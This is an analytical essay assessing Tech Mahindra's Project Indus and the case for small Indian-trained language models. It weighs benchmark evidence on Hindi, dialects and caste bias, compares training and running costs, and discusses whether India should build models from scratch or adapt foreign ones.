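Malhotra conceded that global companies do well in the "basic languages". Their models' Hindi has since improved, though in 2025 it still lagged behind their English. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 29 models on questions from Indian exams and found that they did better in English than in Hindi in every field. The gap could vary widely. Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 70 per cent in English and 44 per cent in Hindi on chemistry questions from India's medical entrance exam, but 91.4 per cent in both languages on one biology test (*IndicEval*, 2026).

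The best models have now almost closed this gap on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Fable 5.2's Hindi score on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, is 99.4 per cent of its English score. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 96.6 per cent. Other companies' models also do well on Artificial Analysis' Hindi index, where *Hindi Language* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 94 and GPT-5 at 91.

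Exams like these probably overstate the models' abilities. Vaidya and colleagues found that most Indian-language tests were direct translations of English ones, and Kamath, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs*, warned that direct translation misses linguistic and cultural nuance. Many Indians also type Hindi in Latin letters. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score well on automatic measures when writing this way, but argues that such scores can hide failures.

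Even so, Indians who don't speak English can now use foreign models if they are comfortable in standard Hindi. Malhotra's premise that these models leave out people who don't speak English now applies mainly to dialect speakers who aren't comfortable in standard Hindi, and he hasn't estimated how many there are.

### Foreign models in the dialects

For these people, the evidence supports Malhotra more, though it is weaker than it looks. Sharma and colleagues asked models to name the dialect of a sentence. GPT-4o scored 4.25 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.6 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100. IndicBERT, a small model pre-trained on Indian languages, scored 89.8 after fine-tuning on the team's own data.

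The comparison favoured IndicBERT, which had trained on 70 per cent of the collection, while the foreign models got only an instruction to name the dialect. A model could also understand a sentence and still mislabel its dialect. One of the sample sentences in the Meerut dialect, for example, is identical to the standard Hindi. Sharma and colleagues did not score the foreign models on comprehension or translation. They show only a few mistakes, such as ChatGPT's translation of a Sirmouri question that means "Do you have pets?" as asking whether someone had ever raised or kept an animal.

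Maheshwari and colleagues offer better evidence. They tested 20 models on four-option questions from the exam that qualifies Indians for university teaching. Gemini 2.5 scored 54 per cent in both Maithili and Dogri, while GPT-5 scored 43 per cent in Maithili and 46 per cent in Dogri. Models with three or four billion parameters scored between 22 and 35 per cent in the two languages, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The questions are hard, and most test knowledge rather than language, so a model that can read Maithili may still score low because it has learned little about Maithili literature.

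Both studies used models that companies have since replaced. Anthropic's current table omits Maithili, Bhojpuri and Dogri but includes Yoruba, a Nigerian language that developers usually treat as low-resource. Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5 per cent of its English score in Yoruba, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87 per cent. If the dialects follow the same pattern, the largest models may be catching up in them too, and small models will have the most trouble. That would be a problem for Malhotra, who wants dialect speakers to have small models.

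So foreign models probably serve the dialects worse than they serve Hindi, but without a dialect score from Makers Lab, there is no good reason to assume that Indus serves them better.

### Cultural knowledge and cultural bias

A model can fail Indians culturally by not knowing their customs, or by treating Indians according to somebody else's prejudices. Malhotra complained to Intel about the prejudices, but much of the evidence is about whether models know the customs.

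In *Introducing IndQA* (2025), OpenAI concluded that its models had "substantial room for improvement" on questions that 261 Indian experts wrote in 12 languages, on subjects from food to religion. However, OpenAI had kept only the questions that most of its strongest models failed, so its models were bound to start with low scores.

Indian training doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models understand what Indians mean but don't say outright. In Hindi, for example, "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try") is a polite way to decline an invitation, but models took it as a plan to attend. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, got 86 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right across four languages. India's Sarvam-105B, more than three times as large, got 77 per cent.

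Sarvam equalled or beat Gemma in every category of the Hindi multiple-choice questions, which gives Malhotra some support. But the reported fractions suggest that its lead was only about three questions. Every model, including Sarvam's, also missed the meaning of a Punjabi saying in which a parent promises to bathe in the Ganga once a daughter is married. The saying expresses relief at having done a parent's duty, but the models interpreted it as a plan to travel.

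The best evidence on prejudice concerns caste, and it counts against Malhotra's premise. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) used questions that hint at a person's caste without stating it and don't give enough information to settle the answer. Open-weight models had an average bias score of 0.60, where zero means no bias, and caste produced the strongest bias of any category. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.71. Two closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did much better, scoring 0.23 and 0.15.

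Llama presumably learned its caste prejudice from text about India, much of it by Indians, and a developer in Pune who trains on Indian newspapers will meet the same prejudice. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) found a skew towards dominant castes in China's DeepSeek V3, and also measured caste bias in OpenHathi, an Indian model from Sarvam. OpenHathi builds on Llama, so this result doesn't show how a purely Indian model would behave, but it does show that an Indian company's model can have caste bias too.

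A model's biases come from its training text and from the people who decide what to filter out and which answers to reward. The developer's country matters mostly through those decisions. Indus, for example, was trained partly on English writing translated into Hindi. Translation leaves most of a text's assumptions in place, so by Malhotra's own reasoning his model should carry some foreign bias too. His team's filter may have removed some of it, but Makers Lab publishes no bias score that would show how much.

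A better version of his argument is that Indians should make those decisions for models that Indians use. They would know to look for caste, which a team abroad might overlook. But they would also have to decide which of India's languages and cultures the model reflects. A Tamil speaker could object to a Hindi-first model trained on northern newspapers for much the same reason that Malhotra objects to an American one.

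## Cost, and whether India needs small models or frontier-scale ones

Malhotra told Intel that few Indian companies or young innovators can afford GPUs, and asked whether a language model really needs them. He said that making India a producer of technology "can only be done with frugality", because the country can't spend a lot on data centres. So his team designed Indus to run on a typical PC or an ordinary server.

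Malhotra is talking about both the cost of training a model, which the developer pays once, and the cost of running it, which somebody pays every time a user asks a question. Indus is cheap to train and to run, but a small model that is cheap to run can still have been expensive to train.

### Running a model without GPUs

Indus doesn't need a GPU to serve a single user. On an Intel server processor, it produced about 34 tokens a second, and a 167-token answer took 4.27 seconds. The size of the training data suggests that each token covers about three Devanagari characters. If so, Indus produces roughly 100 characters a second, much faster than people read.

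It performs less well when many requests arrive at once. In Intel's benchmark, the first token took 8 seconds to arrive with 100 simultaneous requests. With 200, it took 17 seconds for nine in ten requests to receive their first token. That delay might be acceptable in a school, but customers phoning a bank would hang up.

Most users don't need to own a GPU, because they can use a phone to reach a model in a data centre, where many people share the same chips. Malhotra's example of farmers asking their phones about pesticides could work this way. Running without GPUs matters more where the internet connection is poor or the data has to stay in the building. His example of a computer in a village community centre, where children could ask questions in their dialect, fits this case better. But he had Intel's "AI PCs" in mind, and these contain a GPU and a second AI chip, so they aren't quite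 the typical PC of his argument.

Tech Mahindra's later models also moved away from the idea. NVIDIA packages the Hindi model underlying Indus 2.0 for machines with NVIDIA GPUs, as Dhupar explains, and Tech Mahindra deploys the 8-billion-parameter education model with the same kind of NVIDIA software. The company still cites low running costs for schools as a reason for choosing that size, and describes its approach as "less is more". The IndiaAI Mission's subsidies have also made GPUs easier for Indian developers to get.

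### How much training Indus had

A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Indus, with 1.2 billion parameters and 22 billion training tokens, that comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

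Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Two models from Sarvam AI fall in between. Sarvam trained them on 2 trillion tokens, according to ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). The figures below for these two models assume that they use every parameter for every token.

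| Model | Training operations | Compared with Indus |
|---|---|---|
| Indus, 1.2 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Sarvam, 7 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | about 530 times |
| Sarvam, 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | about 5,300 times |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | up to about 630,000 times |

Prediction errors shrink slowly as computing grows, so a model with 630,000 times as much training isn't 630,000 times better. But some abilities, such as the professional software engineering companies use frontier models for, need far more training than Indus had. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. Better algorithms help small developers too, but only if the laboratories publish them.

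Indus was also trained on little data for its size, about 18 tokens per parameter, compared with about 286 for Sarvam's 7-billion-parameter model. Extra training makes a model better without making it slower or more expensive to run, so keeping a model cheap to use is no reason to train it less. Indus has 1.2 billion parameters, but press coverage that Tech Mahindra displays on its own site gave 7 billion as the project's aim, so the final size may partly reflect what the team could manage.

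Intel reports that Makers Lab had spent a total of $400,000 on Indus, although some people had estimated that building a model from scratch would cost millions. Malhotra credited Intel's support with part of the saving, and the figure presumably excludes the value of that support.

Computing was probably the smaller part of the bill. Training the earlier 539-million-parameter version took 48 GPUs four or five days, which would cost about $15,000 at $3 per GPU hour. By the rule above, the 1.2-billion-parameter model needed about five times as much arithmetic, so it would have cost perhaps $75,000. Most of the rest presumably went on staff and collecting and cleaning text. A team that adapts a foreign model also has to pay for those to serve the dialects properly.

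### From "the ground up" to other companies' models

In Tech Mahindra's June 2024 launch statement for Indus, Malhotra called the project an effort to develop a model "from the ground up". He later told Intel that it was "a beacon to the world", because a big IT services company had built it without ChatGPT or Llama. In Tech Mahindra's *AI Delivered Right*, he again took pride in a model built from scratch, and also described Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model that his company made by fine-tuning Llama.

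NVIDIA made the Hindi model that Indus 2.0 is built on by shrinking a multilingual model with 15 billion parameters. Its engineers pruned the larger model, removing the parts that contributed least, and used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They also trained the result on real and synthetic Hindi text and an equal amount of English. This cheap Hindi model therefore depended on a larger one that NVIDIA had already paid for.

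The base of the 8-billion education model is less certain. Malhotra told Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* that its training used only Hindi and its dialects, which would seem to rule out a foreign base. Other accounts are hard to square with this:

- Puri, in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, writes that Tech Mahindra's model was "built with Nemotron", NVIDIA's family of open models and tools, and that the team gave it supervised fine-tuning. In the same list he describes Sarvam's models as pre-trained from scratch.
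- Particle.news' *Tech Mahindra and NVIDIA Launch Hindi-First Education LLM Under Project Indus* mentions a report that the base is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neither company has confirmed it.
- Tech Mahindra's launch statement names no base, and describes Nemotron as something the company was "exploring" for future improvements.

Puri and the unnamed report could both be right, because NVIDIA publishes an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model derived from the same Llama model. But Malhotra told Business Today that the current version was moving to a mixture-of-experts design, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't have. Still, none of these accounts describes the long first stage of training that a model built from scratch needs. Tech Mahindra probably adapted an American model, most likely Llama 3.1 or NVIDIA's version of it, and Malhotra's "only Hindi" may refer to the text his team added.

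The price of GPUs doesn't explain the change. At the IndiaAI Mission's rate of ₹65 an hour, Tech Mahindra's ₹1.06 crore of approved support would buy about 160,000 GPU hours. Training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take about 67,000 GPU hours on NVIDIA H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed. Finding 2 trillion good tokens is harder, since that is about 90 times what Indus had, whereas a downloaded model is already trained.

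### The Nemotron trial

Malhotra's 2026 trial shows how little it can cost to adapt an existing model. He and two colleagues, Rahul Marathe and Neeraj Narwade, fine-tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to answer school science and mathematics questions in several Indian languages, and Tech Mahindra published their account.

The model has about 30 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, which means it consists partly of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so about 3 billion parameters are active at a time. Some layers use attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and takes a lot of computation in long conversations. Others use Mamba, which keeps a running summary instead and takes less computation. The team thought this combination would suit tutoring sessions, which can be long.

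The team first ran a 39-minute test with 1,000 examples on a small NVIDIA machine. The full run used 112,000 records (57.88 million tokens) based on India's national school curriculum. A single H200 GPU finished it in 12 hours and 52 minutes, which would cost about $39 at $3 an hour. The run took roughly 10¹⁸ operations, counting only active parameters, or about 150 times fewer than training the 1.2-billion-parameter Indus from scratch.

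Afterwards the model predicted 87.61 per cent of the tokens in the evaluation text correctly. Its perplexity was 1.63, so its uncertainty about the next token was about the same as in a choice among 1.63 equally likely ones. Both numbers measure how well the model imitates worked answers, and it could predict most of a solution and still get the result wrong.

The team also judged the model's answers for correctness, fit with the curriculum, and language and script. They found that its reasoning carried over well to topics such as Newtonian mechanics and algebra, and that fine-tuning improved its calculations and step-by-step solutions. The model did best in English and Hindi, and its results were encouraging in Sanskrit, Nepali and Maithili, which share Hindi's script. In less-resourced languages it sometimes switched to a neighbouring language, mixed languages or used characters from the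 wrong script, though fine-tuning made its answers in Dogri and Kashmiri more accurate.

Malhotra and his colleagues conclude that better data, better tokenizer coverage and tuning for each language may help more than a larger model. Their trial can't show this, because they tested only one size of model. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original but published no scores for the improvement or for individual languages. They didn't include the 8-billion-parameter education model, a frontier model or anything trained from scratch. Anthropic's Yoruba scores suggest that size matters in less-resourced languages.

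The trial is better evidence for adapting an existing model than for keeping models small. The team says a $39 training run on NVIDIA's model produced a tutor that could explain school physics. The 1.2-billion-parameter Indus, despite the fieldwork behind it, scored at chance on the harder science questions. The tests were different, but adapting an existing model still seems a better way to build a physics tutor than training one from scratch.

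Nemotron 3.5 Lightning isn't small in the sense that matters for Malhotra's original argument, either. It uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, but the computer has to keep all 30 billion in memory. They take up about 60 gigabytes at the usual precision, or 15 if compressed to four bits each. Indus has 1.2 billion parameters and needs only 2.4 gigabytes uncompressed, so a typical school PC could hold it but would struggle with Nemotron.

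The tokenizer is the best technical reason in the trial for doing more than fine-tuning. A team that only fine-tunes usually keeps the original tokenizer, and replacing it takes a lot of further training. *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions* (Palit and Kaur, 2026) describes a middle course that Singapore took with its Sea-Lion model. Training from scratch was too expensive, so the developers took existing models and continued their pretraining. Sea-Lion now covers 13 languages, and for Malhotra's purposes this approach looks like better value than training from scratch.

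### Models or applications

Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of Infosys and the main architect of India's digital identity system, thinks India should put its money into AI infrastructure and applications instead of foundation models. K. Krithivasan, who runs Tata Consultancy Services, sees no huge advantage in building one's own language models when powerful ones are widely available. Palit and Kaur explain the economic case for such views, which is that public money spent on a model can't be spent on public services, and the returns are uncertain. They also recall India's state-owned chipmaker, founded in 1976, which never achieved what the government had hoped.

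Wadhwani Foundation's *India's pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)* objects specifically to public spending on building models. The foundation argues that new breakthroughs make models outdated within months, so the government should pay for datasets and shared computing and let private companies take the risk. It makes an exception for BharatGen's small Param-1 model, which others can fine-tune. The objection hardly applies to Malhotra, whose company gets little public money.

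Naveen Ashish and Jaijit Bhattacharya answered Nilekani in Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*. They argue that developers no longer need vast computing power, and some of their examples, such as better training algorithms, do make training from scratch cheaper. But they also rely on pruning, distillation and Q-LoRA, which fine-tunes a compressed model by training a small set of extra values. All three start from an already trained model. These techniques show that India can have cheap models of its own, but Nilekani's advice allows for adapting existing ones.

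Ashish and Bhattacharya could have based a better reply on the same techniques. If good small models mostly come from large ones, India's supply of small models depends on whoever publishes the large ones. Even a mediocre large Indian model would give Indian teams something to prune and distil if foreign companies stopped releasing theirs.

Some of the scepticism comes from Malhotra's own group. In July 2026, Anand Mahindra, chairman of the Mahindra Group, which includes Tech Mahindra, compared AI with the smartphone, which he said became indispensable because of the apps people built on it (Business Today's *'AI isn't just..'* (2026)). He continues to support India's own efforts. His comparison suits Malhotra's school tutor, which is an application whatever model it uses. But it also suggests a risk for India, because Apple and Google decide which apps their stores carry and take a share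 of many sales.

The tutor also has Indian competition. In September 2026, Bodhan AI, at IIT Madras, released open-weight Indian-language models for education and assistants for students and teachers, according to Business Standard's *Bodhan AI releases open-weight Indian-language AI models for education* (2026). Other developers can now use these models to build a tutor without waiting for Tech Mahindra's.

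### Sarvam's and BharatGen's larger bets

Sarvam has alternated between training models from scratch and adapting existing ones. It trained the small Sarvam 1 from scratch in 2024. In 2025 it adapted a model from the French company Mistral to make Sarvam-M, which drew criticism for low adoption, as Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* describes. In February 2026 it unveiled two mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Tech Mahindra, meanwhile, was moving away from training from scratch.

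Sarvam's core language-model team has about 15 people, roughly as many as Malhotra had in 2024, but they had 4,096 H100 GPUs. Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the company's government support at ₹246.72 crore, around $28 million, or 70 times what Makers Lab spent on Indus. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar told Business Today that he measures progress by how much Sarvam itself knows of what is needed to build a competitive model. A team learns much less of this by fine-tuning somebody else's model.

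According to the Wadhwani Foundation, Sarvam was to have those GPUs for six months. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would supply about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of Kaplan's 10²⁶. Sarvam surely used far less on any one model. Even so, a frontier-sized training run is closer to India's reach than the usual figures of billions of dollars suggest. The research behind such a run is harder to match, because a laboratory tries out many ideas for each model it releases. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for that research.

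BharatGen won approval for about four times as much support as Sarvam. At the same summit, it unveiled a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters, trained from scratch for 22 languages. The money is also meant for much larger models, so it's too early to call the funding poor value.

Size and Indian training haven't guaranteed better results so far. The larger Sarvam model did worse than Google's Gemma 4 on implied meanings. Even so, the state of Maharashtra is giving 2,500 officials Sarvam's Indus workspace, which is unrelated to Project Indus, to draft notes and translate documents (Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work*).

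Jaspreet Bindra, founder of AI & Beyond, admires what these teams have done with so little but told Business Today that Indians sometimes take "too much pride in frugality". He thinks the teams could be far more useful to Indian businesses with more money and computing power. Whether he is right depends on the job. An AI physics tutor for schools probably wouldn't improve much with a hundred times the budget. But the cyber defenders Ashish Tandon wants to equip with Indian models need something close to the frontier, so a cheap model that works well in Hindi wouldn't be enough for them.
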